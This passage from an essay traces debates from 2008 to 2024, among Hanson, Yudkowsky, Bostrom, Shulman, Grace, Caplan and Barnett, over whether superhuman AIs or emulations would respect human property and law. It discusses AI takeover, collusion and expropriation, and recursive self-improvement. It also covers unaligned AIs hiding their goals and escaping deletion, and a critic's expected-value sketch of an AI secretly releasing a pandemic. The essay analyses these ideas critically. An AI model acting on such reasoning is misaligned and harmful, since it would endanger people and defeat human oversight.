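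*Two Visions Of Heritage* contains Hanson's most direct statement about whether they could. He wrote that future people would not enforce a property system that gave most income to a few "ancients", his word for survivors from an earlier era. They would probably enforce limited rights, such as those to land or sunlight, "just to keep peace among future folks". Even ancients who produced nothing would then receive "a tiny fraction of future income, plenty for survival among such vast wealth".

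Hanson's forecasts for investors are hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody would enforce human ownership of most of the world. Humans own almost everything when AIs first arrive, and if they reinvested their profits and earned the same return as everyone else, they would still own most of the world afterwards. His two predictions are consistent only if the human share shrinks to a size AIs will tolerate before they decide to reject it. Yudkowsky asked what the AIs would be thinking as they rejected the old legal system, and how they would replace it. Hanson said he would consider writing a separate post on rebellion against legacies. Yudkowsky's question matters because a process that let AIs cancel a very large property claim might also let them cancel a modest one.

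Hanson also distinguished two ways an AI project might harm people. Its owners might treat the losers of the race badly, or its creations might turn on their makers. Rival projects can protect themselves against the first danger by buying shares in each other, so that the winner owes the others part of its profits. Those shares would be worthless if the winning AI stopped paying its owners. Hanson thought developers had good reasons to guard against that, and that the main risk was a project leader who overestimated his control over what he had built.

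### What the AI of the 2020s resembles

Large language models, the systems behind today's AI assistants, don't neatly fit either man's forecast. They get much of their ability from training on enormous amounts of human writing with enormous computing power. In 2011 Hanson predicted that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to content and computing resources, with new architecture adding little. On that point he did better than Yudkowsky, who typically imagined a small team finding a few deep insights and building an AI in a basement.

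However, the models extract their content from text with a general learning method, whereas Cyc relied on people to enter facts. Yudkowsky had called learning a core trick that could generate many skills, and had imagined an AI absorbing what it needed from the internet.

Yudkowsky also did better on generality. In 2008 he summarised Hanson's forecast as a large population of specialised AIs that matched humans only collectively, though he warned that he might be getting it wrong. He himself thought that nobody would build an AI able to replace a human at biology research without building one that could learn many other jobs. A single language model can now write software, draft a contract and discuss an experiment in biology, which looks more like the general AI he expected than a set of specialists.

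The way the technology spread favours Hanson. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, in 2017, and other companies built their own models on it. By 2026 several firms in the United States and China were offering general-purpose models. A company can also train its model on answers written by another company's model, so some of what one AI has learned can pass to another in ordinary language. Yudkowsky had expected differences in design to make such transfer very difficult.

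In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky described two outcomes that would count against his view. He thought it possible, but unlikely, that researchers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability with little contribution from the AI, and said this would count against him to some degree. It would be a more serious failure if an AI kept improving smoothly, past very clever humans and into mildly superhuman territory, without ever understanding its own workings or setting off an explosion. Progress up to 2026 looks more like smooth improvement by researchers than like an AI improving itself. But AIs have begun to contribute to the research that produces their successors, so the condition that Yudkowsky thought would start the real takeoff may be arriving gradually.

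### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth model a "software intelligence explosion," in which AIs take over the work of improving AI software and progress accelerates even if nobody adds computer chips. The outcome depends on a parameter called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Efficiency here means how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing.

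If r is 0.5, the total research ever done must quadruple for software efficiency to double, so each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before. The AIs doing the research are only twice as productive after each doubling, so the next one takes twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling needs only 1.41 times as much research as the one before, so it takes less time. The table covers the case in which AIs do all the research and their speed rises in proportion to software efficiency.

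| r | Research for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient. On these assumptions, progress speeds up if r is above 1, slows down if it is below 1, and grows at a steady exponential rate only if r is exactly 1. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that such a narrow condition was unlikely to be met. Real research also needs experiments, which use chips. If doubling software efficiency made research only 41% faster, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. An estimate of r from past research therefore can't establish whether progress would accelerate without an estimate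 of how much the research depends on hardware.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, generalize the problem by representing AI progress as a network of causes and effects, some of which form loops. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

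Suppose that 1% better AI produces 0.8% more research, and that 1% more research produces 0.5% better AI. The product of these two effects is 0.4, so an initial 1% improvement in AI leads to another of 0.4%, then 0.16%, and the total stays below 1.7%. If the product were 1.25, each improvement would be larger than the last.

From what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the actual loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. Their current strength favours Hanson's view, since it implies that AI still relies heavily on inputs from outside the loop, but the trend means Yudkowsky's forecast could still prove right. Because the calculation is rough, it is better evidence about the approximate strength of the loops in September 2026 than about how much time is left before such an acceleration.

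They also distinguish narrow improvement from broad improvement. An AI might get much better at optimising benchmarks for AI research without improving at other economically valuable tasks. A laboratory with such a system could pull far ahead on those benchmarks and still depend on other firms for chips, electricity and revenue. Yudkowsky's scenario requires the gains to extend to all the tasks an AI would have to do to manage without everyone else.

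*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI progress with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. According to the paper, the pace of progress does not show when the number has passed 1, because compounding can begin before any acceleration is visible and progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1. Fast progress in 2026 is therefore not enough to vindicate Yudkowsky, nor does the lack of a visible explosion vindicate Hanson.

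Crossing the threshold would not make a takeoff fast either. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that the neutron output of a sphere of plutonium can double in a tenth of a second even if each neutron leads to only 1.0006 others. That doubling takes about 1,150 generations and is quick only because each generation is so brief. If every round of AI development improved on the last by the same factor, a doubling would take 96 years with month-long rounds and seven weeks with hour-long rounds. The length of the development cycle can therefore matter as much as whether feedback is above the threshold, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes it among the quantities worth measuring.

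The property question depends on how many AIs will be at the frontier. None of these models determines that number, but speed does affect it. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If software efficiency doubles once a year, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient. If efficiency doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as efficient. In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a faster transition is more likely to be local, all else being equal. Hanson added that the length of a takeoff has to be compared with other timescales, since a year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month. During the close competition of the mid-2020s, models took months to develop, and people could read each other's papers and change employers in the meantime. That record does not show whether leaks could keep up with much shorter development cycles.

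## Hanson's case for law over values and the first objections, 2009 to 2016

In 1994 Hanson argued that emulations might leave human property alone, and mentioned AIs only in a footnote. In October 2009 he wrote an essay about robots of every kind, urging readers to prefer good law to shared values. Two conversations prompted it. In the first, he asked his undergraduates in law and economics what sort of robots they would like, and most wanted robots that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. They also said that if he chose to become a robot, he should lose all his human privileges. The second was at a workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, where about two dozen experts were mostly happy to let robots be powerful but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing what mattered most.

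### Choosing a country to live in, and one to retire in

Hanson asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want to live near people they liked, sell their skills, buy good things cheaply, and be safe from theft and violence. Someone retiring would care less about selling skills, but the other criteria would still apply. Readers would hardly look for a country where people were sickly and dim, or choose one by comparing answers to an international survey of values.

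Hanson thought people should judge immigrants in the same way, and want them to be capable and law-abiding. Their values would matter a little. If they love hiking, they will crowd the trails, and if they share your taste in food, nearby shops will sell more of it. He acknowledged two larger worries, that a great many immigrants might vote to overturn the law and that very unhappy ones might revolt.

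Hanson argued that while robots were not vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them as productive partners who settle disputes in court. Once robots became vastly more capable, humans would have little to sell and, like retirees, would mostly need their neighbours to respect property rights. He concluded that humans could have a long and prosperous future, provided robots kept the peace with them by "the same law" that robots used among themselves.

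For that condition to hold, robots must need law to deal with each other, which means there must be several of them with conflicting interests and no easier way to settle disputes. It must also be hard for them to keep separate rules for robots and humans. And the common rules must stay bearable for humans even if robots come to write them. A law can apply to everyone equally and still ruin one group. Suppose courts gave every landowner one hour to answer a rival claim. A robot thinking a thousand times faster than a person would have the equivalent of six weeks to prepare its case.

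The retirement comparison cannot justify these assumptions. A retiree chooses among countries whose laws already exist, and can usually move again if the laws get worse. The locals also expect to grow old, so they have a reason to treat pensioners decently. Humans living among robots would have nowhere else to go, and robots would not expect to become human. The comparison is a good argument about what humans should want from robots, but it doesn't show that robots would have a reason to provide it.

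### Whether shared values would be better

One commenter on the essay asked why anyone would stop at law, since engineers who can make robots value obeying it can presumably give them other values too. Katja Grace, who also wrote about the future of AI, made a more careful version of this point in a reply the same year. She agreed with Hanson about one sense of "shared values". If two people each want pleasure for themselves, their values match, but neither gains anything from the match. The people worried about AI, however, meant an AI that wants *you* to have what you want. Grace thought this would be far better in principle than trading with an AI that has different aims. She asked readers to compare what they gain from buying things in the world economy with what they would gain if it wanted above all to please them.

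Grace nevertheless expected law to get more attention than values, and thought it should. People can't predict in detail what a much cleverer mind will do, so they can't easily infer its values from its behaviour. It's easier to check whether it has kept a simple rule. She pointed to companies and other organisations, which already have greater abilities than any one person. It's difficult to check whether a company gave its staff proper toilet breaks, but virtually impossible to work out whether its policy on them is the best one by some agreed set of values. Most people will also have no part in building a given AI, so they would have to trust its builders that its values are good.

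This argument is the best early defence of Hanson's position. It also answers the commenter, because incentives can make an organisation obey a rule without anyone teaching it to value rules. But it works only while somebody can detect and punish violations. In Grace's own example, people pay an organisation to make red paint cheaply, later find that it has fouled the water, and can then pass a law about water. Such correction comes too late if an AI finds harmful loopholes faster than legislators can close them, or if it cannot be held to account for the first harm. Grace accepted that values would matter most if the first AI were so powerful that nobody except its programmer had any say.

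Another commenter doubted that law could survive any great concentration of power. The commenter argued that for most of the past 6,000 years small groups with swords had taken what they liked from everyone else, and that fair markets existed only where something stopped the strongest people from cheating. Competition among many AIs could stop the strongest from cheating, but a single centre of power would have no reason to allow fair markets. The commenter concluded that good law would have to include an effective way of preventing centralised power, which Hanson's essay did not propose. Hanson would presumably have replied, as he did to Yudkowsky in 2008, that no single project was likely to get so far ahead.

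### Shulman's superorganisms

Rivalry might also disappear among billions of machine minds if most were copies of each other. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He called such a group a superorganism, by analogy with ant colonies.

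Shulman started from the value of being able to delete workers. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and at its best, start a copy for each short job, and delete the copy when the job was done. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the most productive and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape this, while members of a superorganism would accept it. In a market where wages barely cover the rent on a computer, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware.

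The same methods would produce trust, because a group could test one saved copy exhaustively for loyalty and then run duplicates of it, replacing each one before its experiences had time to change its values. Such copies could act together without courts or contracts and would need no legal protection from one another. The fear Hanson had relied on in 1994, that robbing one group sets a precedent for robbing the next, would then apply only between superorganisms.

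Superorganisms would also be harder to deter. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, although retaliation would still kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals who attacked would face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace once it had built new computers. If it doubled its numbers every month, it would recover in a little over three months. Humans who relied on the threat of retaliation to protect their property would therefore do little to deter such an opponent.

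Shulman also described how rival superorganisms could trust each other. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside software that everyone could examine. Any team member could warn the outside world of a violation. Messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. The inspectors would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state so that they could not carry secrets home. Enough such agreements could join all the superorganisms into one power. Shulman thought this power might be used to ban dangerous weapons or protect a liberal constitution, but also to set up a permanent tyranny. His abstract for an Oxford talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument from emulations to intelligent software in general.

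Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Evolution has produced close agreement within a single brain and some within families and small teams, but much less within nations. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to the same saved copy will therefore innovate less. Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade would give most of the same benefits more easily. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. It would still need property rights to prevent copies of *other* emulations from robbing or enslaving it.

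This last point is a strong answer to the claim that superorganisms would do without law. It does much less to show that humans would be safe, because law that keeps the peace between groups of copies might not protect anyone outside them. Hanson's reply also didn't discuss the joint inspection teams, which in Shulman's argument would let rivals become partners. A reader suggested that authorities might break up any group that grew too large, as competition regulators do with companies. That could work early on, but the regulator would need more force than the group it was breaking up.

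### Bostrom on human owners among many AIs

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considered whether society could restrain an AI the way it restrains a rich charitable foundation. Whatever its aims, a foundation has reason to obey the law because the state can fine it or shut it down. Bostrom's main objection was that this requires a balance of power. Legal and economic penalties cannot restrain an agent strong enough to ignore everybody else, and unless takeoff is slow, it might take careful coordination to keep any one project from pulling far ahead of the others. He added that an AI restrained by its rivals would still use its share of resources for its own aims, which its makers would consider a waste even if it harmed nobody.

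Bostrom then examined a world of many AIs with strong property rights and little regulation, a model he credited mainly to Hanson. He compared human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had replaced them. Unlike horses, humans own capital and can organise politically. Owners of capital have long received about 30% of all income. If machines do all the work and count as capital, that share rises to nearly 100% of a vastly larger total income.

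Many people would start with nothing to invest. Bostrom noted that 30% of people in Denmark and Sweden report having debts greater than their assets. He thought pensions, charity and taxation could make up for this, because there would be so much wealth. A single country might be able to give every human a generous income while spending proportionally no more than many countries now spend on foreign aid.

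Bostrom was less sure that humans would keep pace with machines as investors. People with both money and skill can often earn more than people with only money, and the machines would be much more skilled. A human could close the gap by having a machine manage her savings faithfully, but she could rely on it to do so only if people had learned to control AIs' goals. Otherwise the machines' share of the economy would approach 100%. Even so, Bostrom accepted that if property rights held, total human wealth could grow despite a complete failure to control AI. This was close to Hanson's claim, although Bostrom expected advanced AI to be extremely dangerous.

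But Bostrom thought human property might not be secure. If the machines transferred wealth to themselves "by hook or by crook", humans might have to spend their capital before they lost it. If this happened at the speed of digital minds, humans might "find themselves expropriated before they could say Jack Robinson".

Fast growth can make up for large losses to theft and fees, but it cannot help someone whose ownership a court or parliament has cancelled. Suppose an economy doubles every month, and a human investor earns the same return as everyone else but loses a tenth of her wealth to theft and fees each month. If she starts with $10,000, she still has about $11.6 million after a year, instead of $41 million. She gets poorer only if she loses more than half her wealth each month.

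Bostrom also doubted that a world of many AIs would last. Two projects might reach superintelligence a few days apart, too close for either to dominate. If research then ran thousands of times faster, a lead of a few days could be enough for one of them to make the next breakthrough and use it against the other. He noted that this would not follow if secrets also leaked faster. The AIs might also unite by treaty. They would have much to gain from avoiding wars and might be able to verify each other's promises better than human states can. To enforce the treaty, they would need an agency stronger than any of them, which would itself be a single dominant AI.

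The agency would serve the parties who had a say in designing it. Bostrom pointed out that bargaining over its design could favour whoever first made an unbreakable commitment, for instance to reject any deal that gave them less than 99% of the gains. He hoped that the parties would instead settle on a norm of fairness as a focal point. Humans could benefit from such a norm if they took part in the negotiations, but the argument does not guarantee them a place. Whether AIs could reach such bargains without humans became a central question in later exchanges.

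### Humans as retirees in *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) again described humans as pensioners, who can no longer earn wages and whose share of wealth shrinks while total wealth grows fast. He suggested that emulations might treat humans much as people today treat retirees, "who we rarely kill or steal from". He expected emulations to feel grateful to humans but to have little respect for them.

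Hanson suggested that emulations might hesitate to rob or kill humans because they might use the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and because they might have many direct social ties to humans. He recommended policies that mix human and emulation institutions. The more humans and emulations keep their savings in the same funds and under the same courts, the harder it is to cancel one group's savings without casting doubt on the other's.

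His forecast also gives humans some allies. Emulated minds become inflexible after a few subjective centuries and have to retire, and running them slowly is the cheapest way to keep them going. Like humans, these retirees would be slow, idle and dependent on savings. A working emulation that expected to join them would have its own reason to protect those who live off their property. The 2009 comparison with retirement abroad lacked this incentive, because the locals had no prospect of becoming like the newcomers. The incentive has limited force, however, because most emulations in the forecast are copies that last only a few hours.

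Other parts of the book make the humans' position look weaker. Hanson expected most wages to go to about a thousand clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. Members would trust their clan more than people now trust their families. The leading clans would know each other well and discriminate against less common ones, and shifting coalitions of clans might dominate politics. Hanson could still claim that a thousand clans, unlike a single dominant AI, would need law, but humans would not belong to any of the clans that made it.

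Voting is an obvious way for such coalitions to take human property legally. Hanson thought that one vote per emulation would work badly and that weighting votes by speed was more feasible. If a typical emulation ran a thousand times faster than a person and had a thousand times the vote, nine million emulations could outvote eight billion humans. In *Superintelligence 17*, a session of Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant observed that most people want universal suffrage, a nearly universal right to reproduce and elections that nobody can buy. It is hard to have all three if minds can copy themselves for money. Another participant expected people to escape the problem by refusing to count digital minds as persons, which would mean giving up on a law shared by humans and digital minds.

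The economist Bryan Caplan thought refusal was likely. He argued on Econlib (2016) that neither most humans nor their legal systems would see emulations as human, and that a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves in effect. Hanson's students had reacted the same way in 2009. Hanson had already argued in the book that emulations' wages would be so low that owning them would bring little extra profit. That weakens the motive for slavery but does not remove the prejudice. Hanson also held that a class without rights is more likely to revolt.

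Caplan was not worried about emulations' economic role, writing on Econlib that they would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. But he thought Hanson's argument against a violent takeover was weak. Emulations would live through millennia in one human year, so in his original criticisms of the book he calculated that even a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity per generation would amount to about a 40% chance per year. He defended these criticisms in a reply to Hanson on Econlib.

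His figure implies about 100 generations a year. The result is sensitive to that number and to the risk in each generation:

| Risk per generation | Risk per human year, 33 generations | Risk per human year, 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

A society run by emulations a thousand times faster than people would go through about 33 generations of 30 years each in a human year. To keep the risk per human year near 1%, the risk per generation would have to be about 0.03%, or one in 3,300.

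Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the era ended, which might be within a year or two. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy much the same. Caplan pressed him to say whether the calculation was wrong, since it implied that humans would probably not survive for long. In another Econlib post, Caplan reported that Hanson gave reaching the age of emulations a score of 5, and 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later. Hanson evidently cared much less than most of his readers would about what happened to humans in his forecast.

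Hanson could have given Caplan a better answer. Caplan's calculation treats each generation as an independent risk with the same odds, but generations of emulations would be closely related. They would come largely from the same thousand people and inherit the same courts and contracts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that those institutions are too weak to protect humans, and that if they are sound they stay sound. Then the total risk is 10% however many generations pass. Caplan's calculation is right if each generation decides anew whether to respect human property. Hanson needed to show that emulations would not revisit that decision, even with thousands of years in which to do so.

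## The argument from trade with unaligned AIs, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months journalists were asking whether AI might kill everyone. Robin Hanson's forecasts had mostly been about emulations of human brains, but the new worry was about AI that wasn't copied from anyone's brain. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) argued that humans could prosper as owners in an economy run by either kind of machine, because controlling AIs resembles a problem that owners already face.

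### Hanson on control and Grace on ants

People who run an organisation usually take something for themselves at the expense of its owners, suppliers and customers. Economists call this a rent, and Hanson used the size of these rents as a rough measure of how hard an organisation is to control. He thought rents were higher in charities and publicly traded companies than in privately held ones, and higher for people culturally distant from the leaders, such as the poor. Competition keeps rents bearable, even though a large organisation is in effect a superintelligence compared with any one person.

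Humans would be slower and less capable than AI managers, and culturally further from them. Hanson thought that rents two or four times as high would still leave humans "a rich and growing future". Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each would be only a small part of the economy.

Whether owners could tolerate a fourfold increase in rents depends on how large rents are now. Suppose shares would return 10% a year if managers took nothing. If managers now take one percentage point, owners get 9%, and would still get 6% after rents quadrupled. If managers now take three points, they would take 12 after rents quadrupled, and owners would lose 2% a year. Hanson gave no figure for present rents.

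His remark about coups also assumes that they happen independently. If 1% of ventures turn on their owners each year, an investor with a stake in all of them loses about 1%. If all the ventures run copies of the same AI, there might instead be a 1% chance each year that they all turn at once. The average annual loss is the same, but over 50 years the investor has about a 40% chance of losing everything.

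Hanson knew that the people he was answering expected something more sudden. For one AI project to overpower the world, it would have to keep its key innovation from rivals, grow from tiny to stronger than everyone else combined, and manage an enormous internal organisation. Its aims would also have to turn out very different from what its owners had seen in testing. He accepted that this was logically possible but thought people greatly overestimated its probability. He expected the transition to take about a decade, which would leave time for ordinary testing to find problems. He also said that chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving agents that people feared. That contrast has weakened since 2023, because companies now sell language models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

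*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the essay, grants that large organisations are somewhat superintelligent but expects AIs to become far more so. People's success in managing groups of humans would then be very weak evidence that they could manage AIs. This is a fair objection to extending the trend far. Hanson noted only that research on managers and owners had not yet shown differences in intelligence to be a problem, and all of that research studied humans.

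Two months before Hanson's essay, Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, examined a popular objection to the hope that AIs will trade with humans, which is that humans don't trade with ants. People who say this usually mean that ants have nothing worth buying, and that we could take it if they did. Grace disagreed with both claims. She argued that ants could clean the inside of pipes, chase pests off crops or look for leaks behind walls, and that we could get almost none of this by force, because we can kill ants and take their crumbs but can't make them clean.

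She estimated what their work would cost. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, and $5 a day might be enough to draw them away from foraging. If a colony of meat ants needs three weeks to strip a 1.5 kg animal, it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh perhaps 50 grams. So $5 a day could buy a clean floor, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. These figures are guesses, but the ants would still be cheaper even if some of the figures were quite wrong.

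Grace concluded that the real obstacle to trade with ants is communication. People cannot explain a job to an ant or offer it payment, and the ant may lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AIs can talk to humans, so this obstacle would not apply to them.

She conceded that the comparison is less comforting in another respect, because ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas AIs will probably eventually be able to do everything humans do. She wondered whether AIs would want to trade with ants for longer than with humans. She suggested only that humans might keep some niche uses for a while after AIs became powerful.

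Grace's simplest example of a bargain also shows how little trade can guarantee the weaker party. If we could talk to ants, we could offer not to kill them if they left the house. Both sides would be better off than if we exterminated the ants, but the ants would still lose the house. An AI could make the same offer to people living on land it wanted, and this would count as trade in Grace's sense even though the AI would be expropriating them.

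Communication also makes fraud possible. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2024 essay about sunlight asked how a society could respect dogs' property when nobody could confirm that a sale had not cheated the dog. Humans understand contracts much better than dogs do, but they might still sign away what they owned to a far cleverer buyer. The commenter expected humans to lose everything very quickly, and suggested a basic income so that the losses would not be permanent.

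### Barnett's case for compromise

Grace showed that an AI could trade with humans, but she left open why it would prefer trading to taking what it wanted. Matthew Barnett tried to explain this in a series of posts and comments in 2024. He started from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Barnett pointed out that an AI might do this because it shares the person's values or because it is paid to, like a plumber who mends a stranger's boiler.

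Pessimists think that only shared values would keep humans safe, and that such values are very hard to instil because a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals could still produce a disastrous world. Barnett thought paid cooperation could be enough, because an AI with strange goals could take a job and spend its wages pursuing them. An extremely capable AI could earn extremely high wages, so it would have no need to overthrow anyone.

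He also argued that taking over the world is a poor plan for most agents, because the attempt might fail and the plotters might be destroyed or punished. Someone might also discover the plot while it is being planned, and every additional ally makes this more likely. If each ally has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, 10 allies bring the risk to about 10%, and 100 bring it to 63%. War also destroys wealth that the two sides could have divided. Well-informed agents should therefore usually prefer a compromise.

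The calculation about allies applies better to people than to AIs. An AI could recruit copies of itself, which would share its aims, and if one copy was reliable the others probably would be too. Shulman had made a similar point about emulations in 2010.

Barnett expected humans to live on capital and government benefits once their labour was worth little. He gave several reasons why AIs would let them. AIs would learn human norms and legal traditions, and robbing humans would be as unpopular as robbing the elderly is now. AIs would also need predictable law for their own long-term plans, and cancelling one group's property rights would make other groups wonder whether they were next. Finally, newer models would make existing AIs obsolete, much as people grow old, so AIs would have a reason to oppose any custom of robbing the obsolete.

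This last reason resembles Hanson's point about emulations that expect to retire, but it is weaker for AIs. An AI that expects a successor to displace it might arrange for the successor to share its goals, and would then get what it wanted without a pension. Barnett accepted that, to treat humans reasonably well, AIs might need some cultural assimilation and some disposition to avoid violence, as well as self-interest.

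Critics doubted that AIs could grow rich by working. They argued that anyone could train another AI to do the same job, so competition would push wages down towards the cost of running an AI, as Hanson had predicted for emulations. Barnett replied that AIs might earn more than this while they were scarce, and that regulation might keep them scarce. He imagined OpenAI's GPT-4o selling its labour for $20 a month, which he thought would cover its hosting and perhaps leave a surplus. He saw nothing wrong in principle with AIs earning subsistence wages.

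An AI that earns only enough to cover its running costs has nothing left to spend on its goals. It gains little from lawful work and has no savings to lose if property law collapses. Humans would own nearly everything, so the temptation to rob them would be greatest. Barnett's argument depends on AIs becoming wealthy owners, but the competition that makes them useful to humans could prevent this.

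Other critics expected unaligned AIs to obey the law only while they were weak, gathering money and trust until they could break it without consequences. The AIs could also collude, since a group strong enough to take over would have more to divide if it left humans out. Barnett replied that he saw no reason to expect all AIs to form one coalition against all humans, because AIs would also differ from each other. And if humans were too weak to threaten anyone, there would be little point in killing them. He compared the idea that AIs would have a reason to do so to the claim that Jeff Bezos has a reason to rob a minimum-wage worker because the worker threatens his power.

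In December 2024 Barnett turned the argument into a proposal. He expected some of the first capable AI agents to be unaligned but too weak to seize power. Their owners could delete or retrain them at any time, so the AIs would have reason to hide their goals and try to escape. He suggested giving such AIs private-law rights, citing Salib and Goldstein's work on the game theory of AI rights. He wanted to keep technical controls on AIs and said the two approaches could work together.

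After making these arguments, Barnett co-founded Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He therefore has a financial interest in the automation he argued humans could survive.

### Crimes that pay

One critic compared the December proposal to giving burglars our money so that they would stop sneaking around. The critic argued that an AI forbidden to own property will look for ways to own it secretly, and that an AI allowed to own property but forbidden to pollute or evade taxes will look for ways to get away with those. On this view, deception comes from wanting something that others want to prevent, and legal rights only change what that something is.

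The critic's main example was an AI that could secretly release a pandemic. AIs don't fall ill, and some of them would profit from the upheaval. Suppose one could double its wealth this way, but had a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. Its expected wealth would be 60% × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now. An AI that only wants to maximize its expected wealth should therefore go ahead, and only a chance of capture above 50% would deter it.

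A risk-averse AI, one that cared much more about keeping its first million dollars than about gaining a second, would refuse to gamble. But the critic's argument would hold even if only a few AIs took the gamble, because a single pandemic could be enough.

Barnett answered that humans would at first still control most of the physical world, and that survivors would retaliate. Later, humans would be too weak to retaliate, but they would also not be in anyone's way. He compared them to hunter-gatherers, who almost never obstruct the plans of people in modern cities.

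The comparison leaves out land. People have often driven hunter-gatherers off land to farm or mine it, without regarding them as a threat. Barnett raised a version of this problem with the example of wild animals that die when people clear forests. He gave three reasons why humans would fare better: they can negotiate and make agreements, AIs may develop norms that protect weaker agents, and humans might upgrade themselves or upload their minds. The first is Grace's point about communication, and the third would help only people willing to become something closer to an AI.

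Much of this exchange was about why people obey rules. The critic thought that almost all humans have an innate drive to do what the people they respect would approve of. Perhaps 1% lack it, and the other 99% will punish them even when doing so harms their own interests. Judges, police officers and soldiers mostly belong to the 99%. In a population of AIs without this drive, nobody could assume that the enforcers would enforce the rules.

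Barnett attributed good behaviour much more to incentives and cultural evolution. He argued that people mostly avoid fraud because it tends to fail, and that cheating spreads when it works, as with students using ChatGPT to write their schoolwork. Humans adopted contract law and banks because these institutions helped them cooperate, and came to respect them afterwards. He expected rational AIs facing similar problems to do the same.

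His example about cheating supports both sides. It shows that many ordinary people break rules when they can get away with it, so human decency cannot be the only thing that keeps institutions working. But schools can make students write under supervision. Supervising AIs is harder if they are cleverer than their supervisors, and any AIs used as supervisors would need supervision too.

Another participant argued for Barnett's side that companies and states pursue their own interests ruthlessly, yet people have found institutions that make them fairly useful. The critic replied that companies and states are run by humans, who want breathable air. Companies also grow slowly by hiring people whose aims differ, whereas an AI could copy itself. Companies and states are therefore good evidence that selfish organisations can operate under law, but weaker evidence about organisations whose members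 don't need a habitable planet.

### Violent and peaceful loss of influence

Barnett thought that AIs and humans with upgraded minds would probably end up with most wealth and political power. In a follow-up to the December proposal, he distinguished between violent and peaceful ways this could happen, a distinction also relevant to the later debate about gradual disempowerment. In a violent loss of influence, AIs kill people or seize what they own. In a peaceful one, the human share of wealth and power shrinks while individual people stay safe and may grow richer. He did not count the loss as peaceful if AIs left people destitute or made the atmosphere too hot for anyone to live in.

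He compared the peaceful case to the decline of landed aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. They lost their dominance to people with new sources of wealth, but many of them invested in industry and lived better than their grandparents. This happened in Britain, but in Russia the Bolsheviks took the aristocrats' estates after 1917, and many of the owners fled. The comparison shows that a declining class can keep its property, but not that it usually does.

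A commenter noted that industrial workers and manufacturers gained on the aristocrats by earning money, but that AIs on subsistence wages could not gain on humans this way. The peaceful transfer of wealth that Barnett predicted would then need some other cause, such as humans giving AIs money or leaving it to them in wills.

Barnett also had a moral reason for accepting the decline. He saw no justification for denying a sophisticated mind freedom just because it runs on chips. Some of his critics disagreed, and the distinction between violent and peaceful change mattered less to them. One said that about 95% of what he cared about was how the universe's resources would eventually be used. He thought that if AIs lawfully acquired most of those resources, the result would be about as bad as a violent takeover.

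Barnett objected to calling such an outcome a catastrophe without explaining why. He imagined AIs owning 99.99% of the universe and humans 0.01%, with every human far richer than today. If humans owned everything at the start, a 0.01% share would make them richer only if total wealth grew more than 10,000-fold, which is conceivable for an economy that spreads across many stars. So people who agree on every forecast could still disagree about whether to fear the outcome, depending on whether they care about human survival and comfort or about how the whole universe is used.

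### Yudkowsky on a little sunlight

Yudkowsky's September 2024 essay was aimed at people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Some of them argued that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He answered by working out what the machines would give up by leaving it alone.

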